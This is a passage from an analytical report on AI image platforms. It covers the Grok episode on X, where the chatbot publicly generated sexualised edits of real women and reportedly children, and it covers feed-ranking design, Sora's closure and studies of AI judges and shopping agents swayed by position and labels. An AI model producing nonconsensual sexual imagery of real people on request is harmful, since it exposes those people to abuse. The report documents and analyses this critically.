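The journalists, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (a campaign group that researches online abuse) and the research organisation AI Forensics each estimated how many of Grok's images were sexualised. AI Forensics published its results in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

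| | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from its sample that there were about three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. The estimate for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

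None of these percentages measures consent. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center didn't analyse the requests or the original photos, so its total could include images of invented people and edits that people requested of their own photos. Still, Conger and colleagues quote a woman who wrote that she hadn't given permission for a sexualised image of herself and demanded its immediate deletion.

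The audience didn't deter these users, and it may have attracted some of them. *Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience, examined 1,625 requests for abusive edits from a single hour on 7 January 2026. Many of the requests about men seemed intended to humiliate them, and the requests were repetitive enough to suggest coordinated harassment. Someone who wants to humiliate a person needs others to see the picture, and a reply under that person's own photo makes this easy.

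CIR expected that people might have opened new accounts to avoid being held responsible, but only six of the twenty most active requesters had joined in 2025. Older accounts can be anonymous too. The public record doesn't include people who considered making such a request but decided not to because others would see it.

### What remained after the restrictions

On 8 January, X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to people who paid for some premium features, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later, X announced that Grok's X account would no longer alter images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Conger and colleagues reported that neither restriction applied to Grok's separate app and website, where people could generate sexual content in private.

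Fontana and colleagues studied what happened on X after these changes. At random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they used ten accounts to visit the page listing Grok's replies, collecting about twenty recent conversations on each visit. They gathered 2,039,067 conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041.

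An AI model, Qwen3.5, flagged 2,643 conversations in which someone seemed to have requested and received a sexualised image of a real person. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, or 3.05% of the conversations with retrievable images. In 57 of the confirmed conversations, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Excluding these lowers the share to 2.94%.

The range from 2.94% to 3.05% reflects only the doubt about those 57 conversations, so it is not a margin of error, and other sources of error could matter more. A single person reviewed all the flagged conversations because the researchers wanted to limit how many people saw disturbing material. When three people labelled a test sample, they sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person.

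The 1,436 conversations with missing pictures are another problem, because users or X may have deleted some of those pictures for being abusive. If every one of these conversations were a further case, the share would rise to 5.8%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much uncertainty the published range leaves out.

A small group made most of the requests. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, but the 170 users with more than one case accounted for 56% of them, and nine users accounted for 20%. The repeat requesters kept making these requests where anyone could see them, so Fontana and colleagues suggest that restricting these users could reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

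The difference between this 3% and the 65% from January doesn't show that the restrictions worked. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted all sexualised pictures, while Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person. By the time of the later study, X had also limited the feature to paying users, who may ask for different things. The researchers have no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether the practice had become more or less common. Such requests continued throughout their study, usually in a low single-digit percentage of each day's image conversations.

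### Did visibility make the practice spread?

Public requests could have spread the practice by showing other users that Grok would make such edits and roughly how to ask for one, which they could then try on another photo. This is plausible because people readily copy prompts on other platforms. However, Fontana and colleagues measured how common the images were but did not measure what people had seen before they requested one.

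The order of events gives some evidence. The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X for early examples. Newswav, a news aggregator, gives the date X introduced its photo-editing feature, and Conger and colleagues describe what happened after Musk joined in.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 December | Earliest recent request The Quint found that Grok had fulfilled |
| 27 December | The Quint found more requests, several from one user |
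| 29 December | X offered users the new editing feature |
| 30 December | Grok had received hundreds of such requests |
| 31 December | Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in swimwear, and interest surged |
| 8 January | X restricted image generation to paying users |

The Quint's early figures are too sparse to show that copying drove the growth from a few requests to hundreds and then many more, though it could have. One person made several requests on 27 December, which isn't evidence that the practice was spreading, and a search can miss earlier posts.

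The new editing feature, which arrived two days before the surge, could explain it instead. An easier tool would have led to more requests even if nobody could see anyone else's. PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) also emphasises how convenient the tool was compared with other apps. Convenience and visibility came together on X, but a private edit button beside every photo would have been just as convenient.

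Musk's post also makes it harder to tell how much the visibility of requests mattered. PetaPixel describes a trend that began with famous people and quickly moved on to people who weren't famous. The timing suggests that seeing an example made a difference. But Musk owns X and has an enormous following, so his post could have set off a surge even if the platform had hidden every other user's requests. People could also have learned about the feature from news coverage without ever seeing a request on X.

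Weak safeguards were another part of the cause. xAI had introduced a mode for sexual content in August 2025, according to TechSpot. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of that year. These weaknesses had existed for months, so they can't explain on their own why the surge came at the end of December. But the demonstrations depended on them. If Grok had refused these requests, people reading the replies would have seen little point in asking.

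Published estimates of the growth can't settle the matter. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that the AI-detection company Copyleaks estimated about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 an hour, or about 112 a minute, during one day in early January. The second figure is about a hundred times the first, a week later, but the two are not directly comparable because Copyleaks gave a conservative figure for the images it had observed, while Oh used a broader category that included anything sexually suggestive. The New York Times counted images consistently before and after 31 December, but included every kind of image.

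The wording of the requests is also ambiguous evidence of copying. More than half of those in CIR's sample contained similar or repeated language, which is what copying would produce. But as on Civitai, some of the repeats may come from one person, or from people who independently chose the same obvious words. CIR also found the requests by keyword search, which would make any sample look more uniform.

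A better test would use X's own records of who saw which posts. If visible requests spread the practice, people who happened to see a successful request should have made their own first request sooner than similar people who saw none. The comparison would have to rely on chance differences in what the feed showed, because people tend to follow others with similar interests.

Researchers could also test this with separate communities, as they could for visible prompts on Civitai, using harmless edits such as turning photos into watercolours. However, harassment may spread differently from harmless edits.

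Visible examples probably contributed to the surge, but nobody has yet shown how much. Even if nobody copied a request, publishing the image beneath the original photo still harmed the person in it by exposing them to an audience that a private tool would not have provided.

### How regulators responded

Sharing also affects which rules apply. The law firm Katten explains that Britain's Online Safety Act treats AI-generated content that users share with each other like any other user content. A chatbot can fall outside the Act if it interacts with only one user at a time, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography.

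Ofcom, the British regulator that enforces the Act, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. On 3 February, it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The law firm CMS reports in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also opened an investigation.

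Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, reports that some X accounts could see pornography without proof that the user was an adult. After X fixed this, Ofcom narrowed its investigation to focus on whether X had protected people from illegal content, including child abuse images and intimate images shared without consent. As of that update, Ofcom had not announced a provisional decision. If it finds a violation, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

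Grok's problems may not have ended by then. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented. On 9 September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

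Indonesia and Malaysia responded faster, banning Grok in January. The OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) notes that some bans ended after Grok gained new safety measures.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and argues that X should have included it, either as part of its own service or as a related system. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the week of 3 December. Vergnolle questions whether new rules are better than vigorously enforcing those that already applied to X.

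## Ranking and display decisions for platform operators

An operator can't avoid favouring some images over others. Even a newest-first feed without vote counts favours people who post often. Ranking and display decisions also affect each other. Showing vote counts has more influence when votes also set the order, and reserving a place for new images helps them less if nobody scrolls down to it.

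### When to show vote counts

Hogg and Lerman found that showing vote counts before people choose saves them time but makes success more unequal. Hiding the counts keeps votes more independent, but if items are ranked by votes, early luck can still determine which ones become most popular, as in Lerman and Hogg's earlier experiment.

A third option is to reveal an image's vote count only after the user has voted for it or passed on it. None of the experiments described so far tested this. In principle, the number couldn't influence that user's vote, and people could still find out what others liked. But some users might click the heart just to see the number, so the "pass" button would have to reveal it too. Creators would still know which images had succeeded and could imitate them, as participants seem to have done in Gautheron and colleagues' pixel-drawing experiment.

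Epstein and colleagues suggest showing the proportion of similar people who liked an item for matters of taste, and a histogram of everyone's opinions for matters of fact. They tested neither idea. The second looks doubtful because some participants in Lorenz and colleagues' study saw everyone's answers, which is close to a histogram, and the group still didn't become more accurate. For a diagram of the heart, a note from someone who has checked the valves would be more useful than any count of opinions.

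### Ranking by votes, by rate or partly at random

Suppose image A has 50 votes from 1,000 views and image B has 8 votes from 40. Ranking by total votes puts A first, but ranking by votes per view, the keep rate of the earlier experiments, puts B first because its rate is 20% and A's is 5%.

If the 40 viewers were a random sample of users, a standard 95% interval for B's true rate would run from about 10% to 35%, and the interval for A's would run from about 4% to 6.5%. B is therefore very probably the better image. But a platform ranks thousands of images. If 10,000 new images were exactly as good as A, about seven of them would get eight or more votes from their first 40 viewers by luck, and a list sorted by rate would put those seven near the top.

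B's viewers may not be a random sample either. They could be mostly the creator's friends, and more views from friends wouldn't correct the error, but showing B to randomly chosen users would. If B still had a rate of 20% after 400 such views, the interval would narrow to about 16% to 24%. If the rate fell to 5%, the operator would learn this without promoting B to everyone.

Raw rates are even less reliable for images with almost no views. A common remedy is to pull each rate towards the average. If the average image gets votes from 5% of its viewers, the operator can add 5 imaginary votes and 100 imaginary views to every image:

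| Image | Votes | Views | Raw rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1,000 | 5% | 5.0% |
| B | 8 | 40 | 20% | 9.3% |
| C | 1 | 2 | 50% | 5.9% |

The adjustment stops C from leading the list on the strength of one vote, but it doesn't give C any more views. A method called Thompson sampling solves both problems. Each time the software builds a feed, it draws a random value from the plausible range for each image's rate and ranks the images by those values. An image with few views has a wide range, so it sometimes ranks near the top and gets more views, which narrow its range.

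All these rules depend on what counts as a view. In the experiment by Abeliuk and colleagues, people had to click on a story to read it, so the researchers knew who had seen it. If sixty thumbnails load at once and the software counts them all as viewed, an image in the corner will get a low rate because few people noticed it. Position strongly affects clicks even in a short list. The top story out of ten got about 30% of the clicks when the order was random, and around 40% when people could also see popularity bars. An operator can shuffle the order for a small share of page loads to estimate how much attention each position gets, then adjust the view counts.

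Ranking by rate doesn't entirely remove the effect of early luck. In one of Abeliuk and colleagues' worlds with keep-rate ranking and visible bars, the story that started at the top stayed there for the first quarter of the experiment and received many clicks.

Ranking by quality can also concentrate attention too much. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* models a market ranked this way and finds that it almost surely ends in a monopoly for the best item. That makes sense if everyone agrees on what is best and wants one copy of it. But people on an image platform have different tastes and tire of seeing the same picture, so a chart dominated by one image could bore them.

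Other models leave some role for popularity. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (2017) describes a market in which a moderate weight on popularity gives the highest average quality. The best weight depends on how hard it is to explore less popular items. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, 2022) assumes that users can pick out the best item only from a small random subset. In this model, popularity ranking can badly hinder good items or match quality perfectly, depending on how the platform uses it and whether users make a small effort to judge quality. Both models assume idealised users, so an operator can't take a weight from either. But they suggest that the right weight for songs, which take minutes to try, may be wrong for images, which take a glance.

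### Reserving places for new images

Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, tested reserved slots at Google, on one of the largest short-video platforms. For the test group, the platform kept some slots for videos that were recent or had few positive interactions, while the usual system filled every slot for the control group. The researchers divided the videos as well as the users between the groups, so that a video that found an audience through the reserved slots would not spread to the control group.

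A video lost its right to a reserved slot once it passed a set number of positive interactions, and the researchers counted only the interactions it got after that. Far more videos succeeded in the test group:

| Positive interactions after leaving the reserved slots | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|
| Over 100 in a week | +119% |
| Over 1,000 in a week | +59% |
| Over 10,000 in three months | +48% |
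| Over 1 million in three months | +51% |
| Over 10 million in three months | +54% |

Some videos shown in the reserved slots therefore became hits, while others were modest successes. The short-term gap between the groups kept widening. Su and colleagues attribute this to creators in the test group making more videos that found an audience. If people's total viewing time stayed about the same, the new hits must have taken views from other videos, probably older ones.

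The evidence that viewers benefited is less direct. In a separate four-week test, Su and colleagues hid a random share of all videos from some users. The number of satisfied daily users, estimated from a model of survey answers, fell roughly in proportion to the loss of videos that could find an audience. The researchers infer that adding such videos would raise satisfaction, but they warn that the benefit may level off. Also, showing people unproven videos isn't simply the reverse of removing videos they might have liked.

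Exploration often lowers engagement in the short run. An ordinary A/B test detects this drop but misses much of the benefit. The drop depends on the method used. When Su and colleagues used a form of Thompson sampling instead of reserved slots, positive interactions with new videos rose by only 1% to 3%, but the number of satisfied daily users also rose over the six-week test.

Reserving places for new images could use more views on a generation platform, because people can make images in seconds. If 10,000 new images arrive each day, giving each one 40 views takes 400,000 views a day, and giving each one 400 views takes four million. Guaranteeing views to every image also rewards anyone who posts a thousand near-identical pictures.

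Thomas Dimson, who worked on Instagram's early ranking systems and later on OpenAI's video app Sora, describes a similar problem with Instagram's old chronological feed in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. Each new post went to the top of followers' feeds, so an account that posted twenty times a day could push a friend's single photo far down. A generation platform could limit guaranteed views per creator instead of per image, though some people would open extra accounts to get around the limit.

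How many places operators should reserve for new items is an open question. Meet the Ganimals gave half of its sixty places to the newest animals, but Epstein and colleagues never varied that share.

### One chart or many

With a single global chart, one image's lucky start can affect what everyone sees. Separate charts for cities, communities or random groups would let different images lead in different groups, as different songs did in the separate "worlds" of the Music Lab experiment.

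Separate charts take longer to collect enough data to rank images reliably. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between an image with a 10% keep rate and one with a 5% keep rate requires roughly 430 views of each, and each of twenty charts that share no data would need that many. Sharing the data would solve this problem but make the charts more alike, as pooling keep rates did in Abeliuk and colleagues' experiment.

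A fully personalised feed is the extreme case, with one chart per person. Epstein and colleagues cite an experiment on Spotify in which personalised recommendations made each listener's choices less varied but increased the variety across listeners. An operator who measured variety only across the whole platform would miss the narrowing for each user.

### One model or several

Offering several models can make answers more varied before anyone votes. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, answers copied from a mixture of models and personas were much more varied than answers copied from one model. But the researchers chose which model produced each answer. On a platform where users choose from a menu, many may keep the first model listed, and the answers would then be little more varied than if the platform offered only that model.

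An operator could instead vary the default model between users. That would make results less consistent, since a prompt refined for one model may work worse with another. It would also make prompts harder to learn from. If Owen copies Ruth's wording and gets a worse picture, he won't know whether the wording or the model caused it. Running several models also costs more and means maintaining more safety filters.

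### Public or private by default

Publishing everything by default fills the feed and gives newcomers plenty of prompts to study. But it also exposes users who haven't noticed the setting and people who appear in other users' pictures. On X, Grok published each result automatically as a reply, which gave abusive edits an immediate audience. A private default is safer, but it doesn't protect users who misread the share button, as happened on Meta's Discover feed.

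An operator can also set the visibility of pictures and prompts separately. Joshi and Yeh's participants preferred to show a prompt only after they had accepted the result, which suggests letting users publish a final picture without their failed attempts. This would remove some useful examples from the feed, since novices can learn from failures too. Nobody seems to have measured how much a private default reduces the number of images shared on a platform, but Sora's feed suggests that a feed can fill up even when people have to choose to post.

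### Sora's feed

OpenAI launched the Sora app in September 2025. People used it to make short AI videos, often starring themselves or their friends, and to browse and remix other people's. OpenAI wrote in *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) that it wanted the ranking to favour "creativity and active participation, not passive scrolling".

The ranking could use what a user had posted, followed, liked, commented on and remixed, their approximate location and, unless they opted out, their ChatGPT history. It could also use each video's views, likes, comments, remixes and requests to "see less content like this", and its creator's follower count and past success. Safety checks could keep a video out of the feed. Users could tell the system what they were in the mood for, and parents could turn off personalisation or limit continuous scrolling for teenagers.

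Most of these signals would suit an ordinary engagement feed. Remixes fit the stated aim best, because a remix means a video led someone to make another. But OpenAI listed the signals without their weights, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a remix counted for more than a like. Ranking by follower counts and past success could help established creators. OpenAI also said the feed would favour "connected content", which helps friends find each other but could make it harder for newcomers without connections to reach anyone.

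The app also interrupted scrolling. Rohan Sahai, who led the product team, told Sequoia Capital that after someone had watched a few videos of one kind, the feed might suggest making one. He said almost everyone who got past the invitation stage made a video on their first day. When people came back, they made something about 70% of the time, and 30% of people posted to the feed.

Sahai presented these figures as evidence that optimising for creation was working. They show that early users made a lot of videos, nearly seven million a day by his account. But Sora's main attraction was a new video generator, and people who had sought out an invitation would probably have tried it whatever the feed looked like. The 70% figure also excludes users who never came back. To show that the ranking mattered, OpenAI would have needed to compare these users with similar users who saw a different feed.

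Interest in Sora faded within months of its launch. Monthly downloads peaked at 3.2 million in November 2025, then fell to 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January, according to Appfigures data in Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) reported that user spending was also falling. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, put the drop in users at about one million to about 500,000.

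OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora. The app and website shut down on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the date developers' access to the model ends.

The closure doesn't show that ranking for creation failed. Every user's feed was ranked under the same policy, so there is no other feed to compare it with. Downloads count new users, most of whom hadn't seen the feed yet, and interest in a novelty app often fades. The content rules were also changing. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted videos of public figures after complaints from families and an actors' union, which removed some of the jokes that had made the app popular.

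OpenAI had other reasons to close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reported that Sora used a lot of computing power during a shortage and that the company wanted to concentrate on other products. The Decoder puts Sora's cost at about a million dollars a day, or one to two dollars per user if the user figures are right. A feed that leads people to make more videos raises this cost, unlike one that keeps them scrolling through existing videos, so the ranking could have worked as OpenAI intended and still made the app harder to afford.

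### Letting AI choose

An image-judging model can rate a new picture before any person sees it, which would help with the shortage of views. It could pick the best of Ruth's four candidates, choose which new images get reserved places, or order the whole feed. But such models can be even more sensitive to position than people.

In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, 300 requests for culturally specific scenes, such as a family lunch in Chile. For each request, the model chose between three or four finished images. It picked the first image in 49% of calls, when an even spread would have given 28%, and reordering the images changed its choice for 60% of requests. People rated how well its choices matched the requests at 0.77 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random choices would have scored 0.73 and perfect ones 0.93. Asking the model three times with different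 orders and taking the majority choice raised its advantage over random choice from 0.04 to 0.065.

A larger model with eight billion parameters showed almost no position bias in Seo's test, but that result may not extend to longer lists of more similar images. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had another model of that size judge groups of eight images that one generator had made from the same prompt. Reordering the images changed the winner in 62.5% of groups.

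The same researchers found that adding a poor image to a group can change which of the better images a model prefers, and shuffling doesn't fix this. In one example, a model preferred image A to image B, but switched to B when they added a picture that was made for a different prompt and that the model had rated 1.1 out of 10. They tested five models by adding fifty different poor images to each group, one at a time. The share of groups in which the choice of poor image affected the winner was 22 to 31 percentage points higher than would be expected from the models' ordinary inconsistency. A feed gets new images all the time, so the order of the best ones could keep changing for no good reason.

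Asking about two images at a time, in both orders, largely solved the problem. Reordering the images no longer changed the winner, and the choices agreed better with human ratings. But comparing eight images this way takes 56 questions, and sixty would take 3,540. An operator could do this for a shortlist, but probably not for every feed.

AI agents that browse for a user are also sensitive to defaults and social signals. *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) tested three fast AI models, which choose between options without writing any text, in a simulated grocery shop. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories. The researchers sometimes preselected one product or labelled it as having the highest customer satisfaction.

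| | Share of choices that went to the target product |
|---|---|
| No default or label | 47–49% |
| Customer satisfaction label | 75–96% |
| Preselected | 97.5–99.9% |

Defaults and labels also influence slower agents that reason in text. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports an earlier version of the experiment with language models. According to Kaltenpoth and colleagues, more reasoning reduced the share that kept the default from 92% to 86%, but raised the share that followed the label from 96% to 98%.

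These settings are quite unlike a feed. The judges saw at most nine images and the shopping agents saw two products, while a feed may offer thousands of images and learn from repeated votes. The shopping agents had almost no preference between the products without a nudge, so the experiment doesn't show that a default would outweigh a clear difference in quality. The label also described satisfaction rather than sales, so following it is reasonable if it is true.

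An operator also has an advantage over the shop because it can remove vote counts and preselected options from what its own judge sees. It can't do that for a user's agent, which reads the same page as everyone else. Human position bias varies from person to person, but thousands of copies of one model may share the same bias. If many users send agents to vote or choose images for them, the agents could reinforce whatever the page already promotes.

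An operator can check for such habits before using a model. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a mock shop that randomly varies product positions, badges and other details to measure how each affects an agent's choice. The same method would work with images, but the operator would need to repeat the check with every new model.

### A test an operator could run

An operator choosing whether to rank by votes or by adjusted rate with some random exposure, and whether to show vote counts, would have four conditions to test. Each condition would need its own set of parallel worlds, and every world would need the same starting images, generation models and safety filters.

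The operator should decide in advance what to measure:

| Question | What to record in each world |
|---|---|
| Do a few images take most of the attention? | Gini coefficients for votes and for views |
| How much does luck matter? | Differences between worlds in the starting images' vote shares |
| Does what people make become more alike? | Diversity of all new images, including those without votes |
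| Do tastes drift apart? | Distance between the typical images of different worlds |
| Do newcomers get a chance? | Share of first-time creators who reach, say, 100 views |
| Do users benefit? | Return visits, images made, and survey answers |
| Does anyone get hurt? | Reports, removals, and views before removal |

The third row would fill a gap in the ganimal experiment, which analysed only animals with votes. Also recording prompts would show whether people had started using the same wording.

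The number of worlds matters because each one counts as a single observation. In the ganimal experiment, which had eight worlds per condition, the estimated effect of social signals on the Gini coefficient had a standard error of 0.019. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.04 among worlds in the same condition. At that level of variation, an operator would need about five worlds per condition for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Epstein and colleagues found (0.077), and nearly sixty for an effect of 0.02.

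Unpredictability is even harder to compare. Abeliuk and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 50 worlds per display to detect the difference they observed between keep-rate ranking with and without popularity bars. Epstein and colleagues recommend the same number. A test with four conditions, 50 worlds per condition and 100 users per world would need 20,000 people. With worlds as large as the Music Lab's, it would need about 140,000, which a big platform could still manage.

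A smaller service could follow Epstein and colleagues' suggestion to start with a few worlds and open new ones, with the same starting images, once the first are full. Each batch should include every condition, so that a holiday or a new model affects all conditions equally. But small worlds show only how the first hundred users respond, and an image's early luck might matter less, or more, after a million users.

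### Choosing between aims

A good test could show that random exposure helps newcomers and reduces engagement by 1%, but the operator would still have to decide whether helping newcomers is worth the lost engagement.

The case for putting engagement first is that a platform nobody visits can't help creators or viewers. Users' time matters too. When Lerman and Hogg put the most recently recommended story first, success became fairer, but people saw more dull stories. But operators usually measure engagement over days or weeks, the timescale on which exploration looks worst. Dimson also says the need for advertising revenue can push a platform towards endless scrolling, which may lead people to create less.

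Operators have more reason to protect variety on a generation platform than on a music site, because users remix what they see in the feed. A small loss of variety can therefore build up, and users may not notice it because they never see the images that nobody made. This argument is weaker for diagrams and other images that can be right or wrong, where convergence may mean that people are correcting their mistakes.

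Fairness matters to creators because early luck can decide the order of images that are about equally good. Someone whose work never got its first forty views has a reasonable complaint. The operator also benefits if newcomers who find an audience create more, as they did in Su and colleagues' test. The drawback of giving new work more exposure is that viewers see more images that turn out to be poor.

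An operator can leave part of the choice to users. Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, reports that Pinterest lets people limit AI-generated content in their feeds, while Snapchat will stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos to anyone in its Spotlight section. User control works reasonably well for a choice between familiar and surprising images, since the person who chooses is also the one who sees the result.

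The women whose photos Grok altered gained nothing from other people's engagement, and no setting in a viewer's feed could have protected them. This is a reason to make safety a condition for entering the feed rather than one factor in the ranking score. But OpenAI warned in its account of Sora's feed that too many restrictions can stifle creativity.

Safety also conflicts with fairness to newcomers, because reserved places give an audience to images that nobody has had a chance to report. Small trial audiences limit the damage but don't reliably catch harmful images. If one viewer in 200 would report a harmful image, there is only an 18% chance that anyone reports it within 40 views, and about one such image in seven would still be unreported after 400. The operator therefore has to check new images before showing them at random.
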